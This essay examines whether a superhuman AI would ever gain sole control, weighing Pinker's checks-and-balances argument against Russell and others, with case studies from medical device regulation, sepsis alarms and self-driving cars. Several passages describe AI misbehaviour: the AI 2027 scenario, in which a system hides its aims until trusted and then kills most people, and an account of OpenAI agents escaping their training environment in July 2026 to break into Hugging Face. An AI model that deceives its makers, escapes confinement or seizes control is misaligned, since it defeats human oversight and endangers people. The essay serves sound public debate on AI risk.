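# Would a superhuman AI be given sole control over humanity's fate, or kept under checks and balances?

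## What is the argument that no one would give a machine sole control?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or leave people permanently without power over their own future. Scientists disagree about how likely this is. Much of their disagreement is about whether people would ever let a machine that outperforms them make decisions of the highest consequence, with nobody able to stop or reverse those decisions. Several scientists and writers, the best known of whom is the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, argue that no one would. Engineers and governments keep dangerous technology under checks, they say, and would do the same with a superhuman machine.

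The argument answers the fear that an AI could kill us, which New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* traces to two ideas. Misalignment means that a system's goals differ from ours. Instrumental convergence means that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and remove obstacles, and people can be either. As Singal points out in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, the people who warn of disaster have long said that a machine could kill us without malice. Their stock example is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips runs out of metal and starts using other nearby matter, including people.

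A more recent version comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with the forecast's darker ending. In it, a superintelligent system waits until its makers think they have got its goals right. It cures most diseases and ends poverty. Then, in mid-2030, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the forecast, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three.

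Other estimates vary widely. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave a figure above 10 per cent for the next decade, and that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton thought this "not unreasonable". New Humanist cites a 2023 survey in which the median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that superintelligence, once it exists, will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, thinks an asteroid is more likely than AI to wipe out humanity. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in late 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people may lose control of machines that improve themselves, and said that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Pinker's side argues that nobody would agree to a handover.

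### The terms of the dispute

Sole control means the power to make the most consequential decisions without any person, institution or other system being able to stop or reverse them. Checks and balances let others inspect, block, correct or undo what a decision-maker does, as when a firm requires two signatures on every large cheque.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman intelligence | An AI system that outperforms people in nearly all tasks of reasoning, planning and persuasion | A phone's chess program beats every grandmaster, though only at chess; the term means a lead of that sort almost everywhere |
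| Narrow system | An AI system that its makers build and approve for one defined task | Software that reads number plates at a car park barrier |
| General-purpose system | An AI system that people can turn to many tasks, including ones its makers did not plan for | A chat assistant that drafts a complaint, repairs a spreadsheet and plans a holiday |
| Safety-critical system | A system whose failure can kill people or destroy essential services | The computer behind a car's anti-lock brakes |
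| Human in the loop | The machine cannot act until a person approves | A banking app that holds a payment until the customer confirms it |
| Human on the loop | The machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene | Cruise control on a motorway |
| Human out of the loop | The machine acts and no person can intervene in time | An airbag |

The airbag shows that taking people out of the loop falls short of giving a machine sole control. No driver can overrule an airbag in the few hundredths of a second it takes to fire, but people kept every other check on it. It controls nothing beyond one car, engineers settled its rule years before the crash, and a regulator can order a recall of the whole model.

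### Five premises

Defenders of the argument rarely lay its steps out in a row. Gathered from their essays and debates, they come to five:

1. Engineers build AI for dangerous work as narrow systems, each for its own task.
2. They test a system before they give it control of anything.
3. People supervise the system while it runs, and can stop it.
4. Other systems and institutions limit both the machine and its makers.
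5. A machine has only the control that people give it.

If all five hold, a superhuman machine with sole control never comes about, however clever machines become.

Testing, supervision and outside institutions are successive safeguards, so the argument can hold even if one of them fails. Suppose each misses a dangerous fault one time in ten. If the misses are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If a single cause defeats all three, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the rate rises towards one in ten. The argument therefore depends a good deal on whether a superhuman machine, or the haste of its builders, would be such a cause.

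The argument depends on the fifth premise because the others only describe how careful people behave when they decide what to hand over. Their care doesn't protect anyone if a system can end up with control that nobody decided to give it.

The word "would" is also ambiguous. The argument could be advice that no one *should* give a machine sole control, which hardly anybody in this dispute rejects, or a prediction that no company or government able to build such a machine *will* do so. Defenders get from the advice to the prediction by saying that the mistake is too stupid for anyone competent to make, and their critics dispute this step.

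### Pinker's essay

The best-known statement of the argument is Steven Pinker's essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. It appeared in *Possible Minds*, a 2019 collection edited by John Brockman, in which contributors responded to Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control through feedback), had warned that a machine able to learn would be under no obligation to decide as people would wish. Pinker challenges two fears that grew out of that warning.

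Pinker thinks the fear that intelligent machines will want to rule us confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. In our own species, natural selection, a competitive process, happened to combine reasoning with a drive to dominate rivals and amass resources, but people designing a machine don't have to copy that combination. He adds that even a system with a will to power would achieve nothing without human cooperation. His advice about a Doomsday Computer that is malevolent, universally empowered, always on and tamperproof is "Don't build one."

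That is good advice, but it assumes that the builder can recognise a Doomsday Computer from its specification. Nobody would ask for a malevolent machine, but the other items on Pinker's list are closer to what ordinary customers want. Banks and power companies pay extra for machines that never go down and that outsiders cannot tamper with, and they connect them to many things. So most of the protection has to come from refusing to give a machine universal power, but a system could acquire much of that power gradually, with a sensible reason for each addition.

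The other fear is the value-alignment problem, in which a machine literally and relentlessly carries out the goal we gave it, at the expense of everything we forgot to mention. In one story, a system told to keep the water behind a dam at a set level floods a town. In another, a system told to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Pinker calls these stories "self-refuting" because they need designers gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine and "so idiotic that they would give it control of the universe" without testing it. They also need a machine that is brilliant enough to rewire brains but misunderstands a simple instruction. He says intelligence consists of balancing conflicting goals and reading a speaker's intention, so an engineer could not forget to build in those abilities.

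"Self-refuting" is too strong a word. A person or company can be both brilliant and careless, so Pinker is making a judgement about likelihood, that people able to build such a thing would very probably test it first. That judgement may well be right, but it needs evidence about how people behave as well as logic.

Pinker's point about the blundering machine has a deeper problem. In the same essay, he separates goals from intelligence. If he is right, a system can understand what its users meant and still be set up to pursue something else, just as a swindler can understand what his victim wants. But the argument about control depends only on Pinker's claim about the designers. If they never hand over the power, it matters much less whether the machine would have misread its instructions or ignored them.

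Pinker's argument rests on a more general claim that laws and norms, rather than technology, determine how repressive a society is. He uses the example of surveillance, noting that rich democracies could long ago have put a camera in every bar and bedroom but have not done it, whereas Enlightenment thinkers were jailed and guillotined in the age of quill and inkwell. If technology drove repression, he reasons, Western societies should have become steadily less free as their machines improved. He expects laws and norms to matter in the same way for AI, so on his account a machine's potential power is a poor guide to how much power a society will let it have. He describes AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop in increments, design to meet several conditions at once, test, and keep adjusting for safety, in a culture that has become far more careful about human life than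 it was a century ago.

### The debate with Stuart Russell

Pinker's most useful opponent has been Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook and later wrote *Human Compatible*, a book on keeping control of AI. The two spoke on a podcast in June 2020, and the Future of Life Institute published the transcript as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020).

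Pinker mainly argued that the disaster stories all feature a machine with one goal, and that nobody designs even stupid machines that way. A car is built to get from A to B quickly, but it also has brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He thought handing the planet's infrastructure to an untested system with one vague goal was "so self-evidently moronic" that engineers didn't need to be warned about it. He also used an old remark of Russell's against him. Russell had said that engineers have no special term for a bridge that stays up, because staying up is part of what they mean by a bridge. Pinker argued that avoiding idiotic side effects is likewise part of what we mean by AI.

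Russell called the contrast between one goal and many "a complete red herring". The textbook way of building AI, which he said he bore some responsibility for, is to give an optimising system an objective and let it find the best means. Adding goals does not change the structure. Suppose a designer scores each possible future on *k* goals, g₁ to gₖ, and gives each goal a weight. The total is

U = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₖgₖ

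which is one number, and that number puts all possible futures in order from worst to best. However many goals go in, one ranking comes out. The system then steers towards the top of the ranking, so everything depends on whether the ranking matches what people want.

Pinker's dam shows how an objective can fail to match what people want. Suppose the controller has two goals: hold the water level within limits, and never flood the town. In future A, the level stays within limits nine days out of ten and the river below the dam keeps flowing. In future B, the level stays within limits every day, but the river dries up because the controller lets almost no water through. The town is safe in both. The controller picks B because the score doesn't include the river. A designer can add a third goal for the river, but the system can still sacrifice whatever else was left out, and even an objective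 with a thousand terms would probably omit a million more that belonged there. Russell's example was the colour of the sky. No list of human values mentions it, because nobody has ever had to decide it, but a lot of people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes. He said an optimiser will typically push the unlisted quantities to extreme values because doing so achieves a little more of the listed ones.

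Pinker was not persuaded that this mattered in practice. He said the scare stories still involved a single goal, and he questioned whether AI researchers needed a warning against such an absurd project. Russell invited him to write out the correct objective in his next paper so that others could look for ways it fails.

Russell has the stronger argument about goals, since a longer list of them makes particular accidents less likely without solving the general problem. But the ranking argument doesn't show that people would put such an optimiser in charge of the world. Pinker could accept nearly all of it and reply, as he more or less did, that these are excellent reasons to build tools for specific problems and to let no general optimiser act unchecked. He also replied that the world's complexity, which makes it impossible to foresee everything a superhuman system might do, would limit the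 system too. It could not predict people's chaotic reactions, and it would have to learn about the physical world through experiments it could not rush.

Late in the conversation, Russell recalled a Facebook exchange in which LeCun told him there was really no risk, since you would have to be extremely stupid to put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it globally. Russell gave the example of optimising click-through, the rate at which users click on what a site shows them. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped using click-through years ago. It had stopped because click-through was the incorrect objective, so a company full of very able people had made the mistake its own chief scientist thought nobody would make.

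The anecdote seriously weakens the prediction that competent engineers will not deploy a bad objective at global scale. It is weaker evidence that they would lose control of the system. Facebook noticed the problem and changed the objective, and it could have switched the system off at any point. The check worked, but only after the system had been choosing what enormous numbers of people read.

Russell's other example came from the inventor Danny Hillis, who suggests thinking of the fossil fuel industry as an algorithm that maximises profits and ignores the harm. Russell said that people pointed out the danger a hundred years ago and lost anyway. Pinker preferred the simpler explanation that people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source of it, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. Pinker's explanation is probably right, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who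 relies on institutions to restrain a profitable technology, because it describes institutions failing to do so for a century even without a clever adversary.

Russell and Pinker disagreed less than their tone suggested. Russell said he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy us. He thought we would probably get early warnings, and then either work out how to make the systems provably safe or put very strong restrictions on further development. But this depended on people talking about how things could go wrong. In nuclear engineering, he said, someone is supposed to ask what happens if the molten sodium in the pipes meets the water on the turbine side, and a culture of safety consists of people asking that kind of question. Pinker agreed that engineers should anticipate failures and "test the living daylights out of" any system before it controls anything,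 though Russell doubted that tests could settle the matter for a system more capable than its testers. Pinker still objected to the word "existential", and to devoting scarce intellectual effort to scenarios he considered exotic when climate change, pandemics and nuclear war needed attention.

Russell's forecast relied on there being enough time for early warnings to be useful. In 2020 he expected superhuman AI by the end of the century, later than most of his colleagues did, which would leave decades to act on such warnings. But in the same conversation he described a general facing an AI opponent in a war that moves too fast for him to think.

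### Who else holds the position

In July 2024, Michael Shermer, the editor of *Skeptic* magazine, gave seven reasons for doubting the danger in Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, crediting some of them to Pinker. Shermer adds that technology improves in small steps, as cars did from anti-lock brakes to lane warnings, and that even fast progress has left room for ethical deliberation and "appropriate checks and balances." If a machine did develop an unforeseen motive, he argues, there would be warning signs and time to reprogram it. Pinker relies mainly on the good sense of designers, while Shermer relies on people having time to respond, so his version is weakest if a system can do its damage faster than people can react.

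Shermer also cites the roboticist Alan Winfield, who argues that disaster would require five steps: we build AI equal to a human, it comes to understand fully how it works, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts to consume resources, and we fail to pull the plug. Winfield concludes that the risk is improbable, though not impossible. Pinker has made the same complaint more rudely. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him on people who keep "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". But a chain of five steps is not necessarily very improbable. If each step has an even chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole chain has a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. If each has four chances in five, the probability is 33 per cent, which is the top of Alexander's range. The size of the risk therefore depends on how likely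 each step is, and that still has to be argued step by step.

LeCun's version of the argument, as Russell tells it, is that engineers will not give a powerful system the wrong objective. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, and they want safety work to concentrate on limiting the power. They also expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Their version assumes the least about human psychology, because it requires only that hospitals and regulators stay as slow and cautious as they usually are, not that anyone be wise about superintelligence.

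In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk interviews Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford. Kaplan says that something like artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most kinds of thinking, may already exist. He still ranks extinction by AI alongside aliens landing tomorrow, and he regards biological and nuclear war as the real dangers.

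### What has been overtaken since 2019

In his 2019 essay, Pinker also argued for calm because the AI of the day was not very good. He called each system an "idiot savant" that could handle only problems with well-defined inputs and outputs, enormous training sets and an unchanging environment, where "no stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning is necessary". In the 2020 debate he said that deep learning, the method behind today's systems, had in some ways already reached its limits, and cited a voice assistant that cannot handle a request for music players without a camera. Russell was also unimpressed, and said "I just smile" when people told him that they would scale these systems up by another three orders of magnitude and get something more intelligent than humans.

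Neither of them would want to rely much on those remarks now. In later remarks, recorded in Aaronson (2022), *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Pinker doubted that bigger language models would stop making the blunders of smaller ones, and observed that no one was using GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, to answer email or write a legal brief. People now use its successors for both. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, goes through these predictions one at a time. He notes that GPT-4 could add one trophy to two, which GPT-3 had trouble doing, and credits an internal OpenAI model with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow.

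Another of Pinker's sentences from 2019 is no longer accurate. He wrote that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, got out of their training environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, and into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Singal notes that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. The agents were still a long way from taking over the lab, and Kaplan is not especially alarmed by the incident.

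Pinker has conceded part of this. When Alexander challenged him to a public debate in September 2026, he declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) and stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous. According to a summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly AI companies would release their products. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without constraints seriously as risks, and proposes careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

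The failure of the old claims about ability damages the argument less than Alexander's list might suggest. "Test it first" and "keep someone who can stop it" do not assume that the machine is stupid, and Kaplan shows that a person can think very highly of AI and still reject the extinction story. The admission about recklessness seems to me to weaken the argument more. The 2019 essay relied on designers being too sensible to hand control to an untested machine, and a designer who releases products recklessly does not fit that description. Pinker has accordingly changed his remedy to independent oversight, which people ask for when they no longer trust the builders' good sense to be enough.

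Part of the argument depends on an older claim about ability. Pinker has long maintained that intelligence is a collection of gadgets, each good for particular problems, and in the exchange with Aaronson he concluded that the future held no omnipotent superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets". He asked why engineers shouldn't build the best possible translator and, separately, the best possible driver, without caring whether the driver would also make a good babysitter. If ability comes in separate pieces, engineers will build narrow systems for dangerous work because no other kind works well. Alexander replies that in practice the abilities have risen together, often without specific training for each. He cites an analysis by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' scores on any given benchmark. That does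 not prove that intelligence is a single thing, and Pinker could fairly say that a common factor is a statistic, not a mechanism. But customers can now rent one general-purpose system that works as a translator, a programmer and a research assistant, so anyone who uses only narrow systems for dangerous work must have a reason other than that general ones don't work well.

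## Are AI systems in safety-critical work built for narrow tasks?

Engineers also prefer narrow systems because they can prove much more about them than about general ones. A simple lift controller that responds to twenty on-off signals can receive about a million combinations (2²⁰), and a computer can test them all in an afternoon. A chat assistant that accepts a hundred words, each from a vocabulary of ten thousand, can receive 10⁴⁰⁰ different requests. Engineers can only ever test a tiny fraction of those, and they don't know in advance which ones matter.

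When a system's failure could kill people, its maker often has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for one stated use. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of physicist Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, reduces this requirement to the probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that number.

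A safety claim depends heavily on the system's stated use. If a manufacturer shows that a braking computer fails less than once in a hundred million hours, it has shown this for a particular car with particular sensors, and the number no longer means much if another firm installs the same computer in a lorry. A narrow task makes the safety claim small enough to check, but it doesn't guarantee safety. The flight software behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, had one narrow job.

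### An eye test that no doctor reads

Medicine is a good place to watch this happen, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it authorises. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the images. IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can end in blindness. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, explain how it works and report the trial that helped to persuade the FDA. (The authors list IDx, the maker, among their employers.)

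1. A member of the clinic's staff, after four hours of training, takes four photographs of the patient's retinas.
2. One algorithm checks the photographs for focus, exposure, colour and coverage, and prompts the operator to try again if they are too poor.
3. Separate detectors search for marks of the disease, such as bleeding and tiny bulges in the blood vessels.
4. A last algorithm combines the detectors' results into one answer: the patient has more than mild disease, or doesn't.

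The makers locked the software before the trial, so nobody could tune it to the results. They had also discussed two targets with the FDA: the system should catch more than 85 per cent of the people who had the disease (sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5 per cent of those who didn't (specificity). The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care offices. Expert photographers took a second, wider set of pictures of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them to provide the right answers.

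The researchers could compare the two sets of results for 819 people. The system caught 173 of the 198 who had the disease (87.4 per cent) and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't (89.5 per cent). The statistical model the researchers had chosen beforehand adjusted these rates to 87.2 and 90.7 per cent. Both adjusted rates exceeded their targets, though the first did so only narrowly. Its margin of error ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true rate could be a little under the 85 per cent target.

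The FDA then authorised the system for one use, in adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. That limit made it reasonable to let the system decide without a doctor. Its worst possible errors are sending a healthy person to a specialist and missing someone who needed one, and the trial measured how often it made each.

The accuracy figures from the same trial have a narrow scope. Eleven people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, but the system was not instructed to look for glaucoma and flagged only five of them. An almost identical version had caught 97 per cent of diabetic retinopathy cases in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower rate in the trial partly to clinic staff taking worse photographs than professionals do, and partly to a tougher standard of comparison. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic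 system IDx-DR*, a later study, compared the system with eye doctors' own examinations. Every figure for sensitivity and specificity fell once the researchers counted patients whose eyes the system could not photograph or read. If moving one locked program from the laboratory to the clinic can lower its detection rate by ten percentage points, a hospital should not assume much about a general-purpose model that moves from writing letters to choosing drugs.

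### The regulator's list

The FDA's list held 1,614 AI devices in September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them and heart medicine for 154. None uses generative AI, the technology behind chat assistants, although ChatGPT had been publicly available for nearly four years. A spokesperson for the US health department confirmed to MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI devices.

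This is about the best evidence there is for the first premise. A large regulator has allowed AI into dangerous work one device at a time, and has so far kept out general-purpose AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A maker that plans to update its software can file a change control plan, which lists the modifications in advance and describes how the maker will assess each one.

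The list is weaker evidence that the devices have been clinically proven. Mesko counts 1,553 devices, or 96 per cent, that came through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This route requires performance testing but no new clinical trial, and few of the devices have had a trial like IDx-DR's.

### Slow adoption and the sepsis alarm

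Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect a list like this. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between inventing an AI method, building a product with it, and getting people to use the product. Invention can be very fast, but they expect delays in dangerous work at the last stage, because complicated models are hard to test against every condition in which they will be used.

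They had earlier collected about fifty uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do, such as judging whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk. Most used decades-old statistical methods, usually some form of regression, which weights each factor and adds up the results. None used transformers, the design behind today's language models. They infer "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" from this and from the regulation of medical devices. They predict that slow adoption will remain the norm for highly consequential tasks, and this has held up for medical devices.

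Narayanan and Kapoor's main cautionary example is an alarm for sepsis, a reaction to infection that kills many hospital patients. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, had reported that the alarm was highly accurate in its own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor blame complex models with too many inputs, which make such errors hard to catch.

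The example fits their argument less well than they suggest, because hospitals used an old method, as the theory of slow adoption predicts, but adopted it carelessly. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes that first version as a penalised logistic regression, a simple method of the kind the essay associates with caution. It was also narrow, with one task and a fixed set of inputs. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, and the paper notes that health systems commonly install such tools without checking them on their own patients.

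Epic replaced the model in 2022 with a more complex one, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found it better than the old one at every site. With the alarm set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 74 and 87 per cent of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. The proportion of false alarms is higher when every prediction is counted separately instead of every patient, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new model, and more than a hundred health care organisations had stayed with the old one.

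Slow adoption supports the first premise only if people use the delay to check the systems, as they largely do at the FDA. Outside researchers found the fault in the sepsis alarm after the product had spread, and a doctor still decided how to respond to each alarm.

Narayanan and Kapoor maintained their view in a September 2025 companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, but acknowledged that nobody can predict the social effects of powerful technologies from the technology alone. Their examples are AI companions and the delusions some people develop while using a flattering chatbot, both of which surprised most observers. This matters here because those products never had to pass the checks applied to safety-critical systems. A critic in *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous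 with earlier technologies.

### Proposals to make narrowness a rule

Several writers have proposed something firmer than a habit of caution, which can lapse. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early proposal in a 2012 critique of a research group that worked on the dangers of AI. He distinguished tools from agents. Google Maps is a tool because it works out a good route and lets the driver decide whether to take it, whereas an agent would work out the route and then drive. Karnofsky thought developers could build very capable AI as a tool, and that this would be much safer. His "tool AI" could still be completely general, because the restriction is on what the machine does with its answer.

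Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a different approach in a 2019 report on what he called Comprehensive AI Services. He argued that people can get the benefits of general intelligence from a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with bounded time and resources. Some services would develop new ones. A service may act by itself and far outperform people at its task, but no machine in the collection needs long-range goals of its own. Drexler was partly forecasting, so his scheme forbids little, but he argued that developers can do without the dangerous kind of machine, one that has such goals.

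In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes prohibiting AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. He considers systems with only one of these properties, such as a bot that bids in auctions, the least worrying. Systems with two have more uses but require major efforts to manage the risk. He would also cap the computing power that goes into AI so that nobody can build a superintelligence. Developers could still combine several limited components into a broad and capable system, provided that people can follow what each part does.

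An insulin pump shows how the rules differ.

| Proposal | What it permits | What it forbids or avoids | Applied to an insulin pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI (Karnofsky) | Working out the best plan, on any subject, and showing it | Carrying out the plan | Software recommends a dose and the patient presses the button |
| Comprehensive AI Services (Drexler) | Acting within a bounded task, at any level of skill | One agent with open-ended goals across many tasks | A dosing service runs the pump, and other services design a better one |
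| Keep the Future Human (Aguirre) | Autonomy, generality or high capability, and with great care two of them | All three at once to a high degree | The pump sets doses by itself, with a known failure rate, but no superhuman general agent runs it |

Karnofsky's rule, read literally, would ban airbags, although he had far more capable machines in mind. Drexler and Aguirre both allow for machines that act, which fits how engineers work in practice. Aguirre adds the most demanding condition, that an autonomous system should come with guarantees limiting what it can do. Ideally these would be mathematical proofs, for example that a person can always shut the program down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs. Aguirre admits that extending this to large AI systems is "a very ambitious program", and he answers "a clear…maybe" to the question of whether people can manage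 powerful tools.

### Why general systems get in anyway

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, replied to the idea of tool AI in 2016. He argued that firms selling AI that only advises will lose to firms selling agents, because customers who want results will prefer agents. In his view, agents act faster because they don't have to wait for a person to read advice and act on it. They can also learn faster, because they can choose what to try next and see what happens.

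Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this. They write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that if a person must approve every action, then in most cases either the approval becomes a rubber stamp or the product is "outcompeted by a less safe solution". They favor arrangements between full approval and none, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires. Their model is the nuclear reactor, where tightly limited automatic tools do the parts that are too fast for people, and people keep control of the plant.

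The reactor is a fairly good counterexample to Branwen's argument, since its tools act and are still narrow. His argument is much stronger against Karnofsky's proposal than against Drexler's. It remains unclear whether a buyer who wants a machine that acts will accept a hundred limited ones instead.

Many probably won't be, because a company can reuse a general model for the next task instead of paying to build another narrow one. In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced that its software had obtained European certification to detect 182 findings on scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis, and to help draft the report. Its chief executive said that hospitals had previously had to piece together separate tools for each condition and body region. The firm's range is narrower in the United States, where a2z Radiology AI and DeepHealth's *DeepHealth to Offer a2z Radiology AI's Report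 Drafting in Europe* (2026) lists 26 findings across three FDA-cleared devices, all for scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Another firm, Aidoc (2026), used the same foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many tasks) for its FDA-cleared software for sorting urgent abdominal scans and for a tool that drafts chest X-ray reports.

These products have narrow official uses but increasingly run on general-purpose models. Regulators respond by judging each use separately. a2z says that it tested every one of the 182 findings against criteria set in advance. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the US FDA insists that a manufacturer evaluate the finished device, whoever made the foundation model inside it. So a general model spares developers from building each tool separately, but they still have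 to prove that each one works.

But testing the software on each of the 182 findings separately does not test it as a whole. Suppose it raises a false alarm for each finding in 1 per cent of healthy scans, and that the errors are independent. About 84 per cent of healthy patients would then have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁸²). The 1 per cent is invented, and a2z's real rates may be much better. A fault in the shared foundation model could also cause errors in many findings at once, a common-cause failure that separate narrow systems make less likely.

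AI can also enter safety-critical work without any approval. In the United States, whether the FDA regulates a piece of software depends on what its maker intends it for. The Congressional Research Service lists uses that fall outside the agency's authority, including administrative support, general wellness, and advice to a clinician who can independently review the basis for it. A hospital can therefore buy a general-purpose assistant to write letters. If a doctor then asks it which antibiotic to give, the assistant is being used for safety-critical work that nobody built, tested or approved it for. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Patients also use general-purpose tools for their own care. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, a researcher cited a finding that nearly a quarter of people who use language models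 had used one for mental health.

The first premise doesn't apply to this case, because it is about systems that engineers build for dangerous work, and nobody built the letter-writing assistant for that.

### Advice and control in each field

How much this matters depends on what the general-purpose model is allowed to do. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices includes a scale that is useful well beyond medicine. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists its four levels: software that only informs, software that directs a person's action, software that acts while a professional supervises, and software that acts entirely by itself. The software moves from giving advice to having control at the third level. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) puts a health risk score at one end of the scale and prescribing medication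 at the other.

In **medicine**, the systems that regulators have approved to exercise control are narrow, while general-purpose models mostly advise. Aidoc's drafting tool leaves final approval to the radiologist, and a2z's leaves the diagnosis to the physician. This is starting to change. An FDA pilot scheme lets companies collect real-world data without the usual authorisation before sale, and one participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent, which talks to patients directly instead of only advising a doctor.

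The discussion paper discusses a further move away from narrow approvals. Generative systems have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, so the FDA is considering assessing their competence, an approach inspired by how physicians train and qualify. The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that it has been reluctant to do so in the past, and the paper only requests comments and sets no rules. Still, a medical licence is close to the opposite of a narrow approval, because it lets the holder use judgement across thousands of situations that no examiner tested. If the FDA licensed software that way, the premise that safety-critical AI is built for narrow tasks would fail in medicine, the field that now supports it best, and patients would depend on testing and supervision rather than on the software's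 narrowness.

In **driving**, AI has full control, and the system is built for one task, though street conditions vary endlessly. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the development of self-driving cars with that of AlphaZero, which took hours to learn to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took over two decades because developers could not let them learn from crashes at scale. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, came out ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was heading for closure in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of that difference. They are probably right, but car crashes put unusually strong pressure on companies because everyone can see them and knows whose car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that firms race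 to the bottom on safety when others bear the consequences.

**Cyber defence** is a poor fit for narrow systems. A defender has to read unfamiliar code and respond to opponents who deliberately do what nobody anticipated, so most of a system's value comes from its general ability. General-purpose models had entered this work by late 2026. Such a model is only advising when it reports a weakness in a program, but it has control if it is permitted to install the repair or cut a machine off from the network. Engineers can keep those permissions narrow even when the model is broad, which is probably the strongest support for the premise in this field. Such limits can be hard to enforce, however. OpenAI had meant to confine the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but their general skill at breaking into computers worked just as well outside the boundary as inside it.

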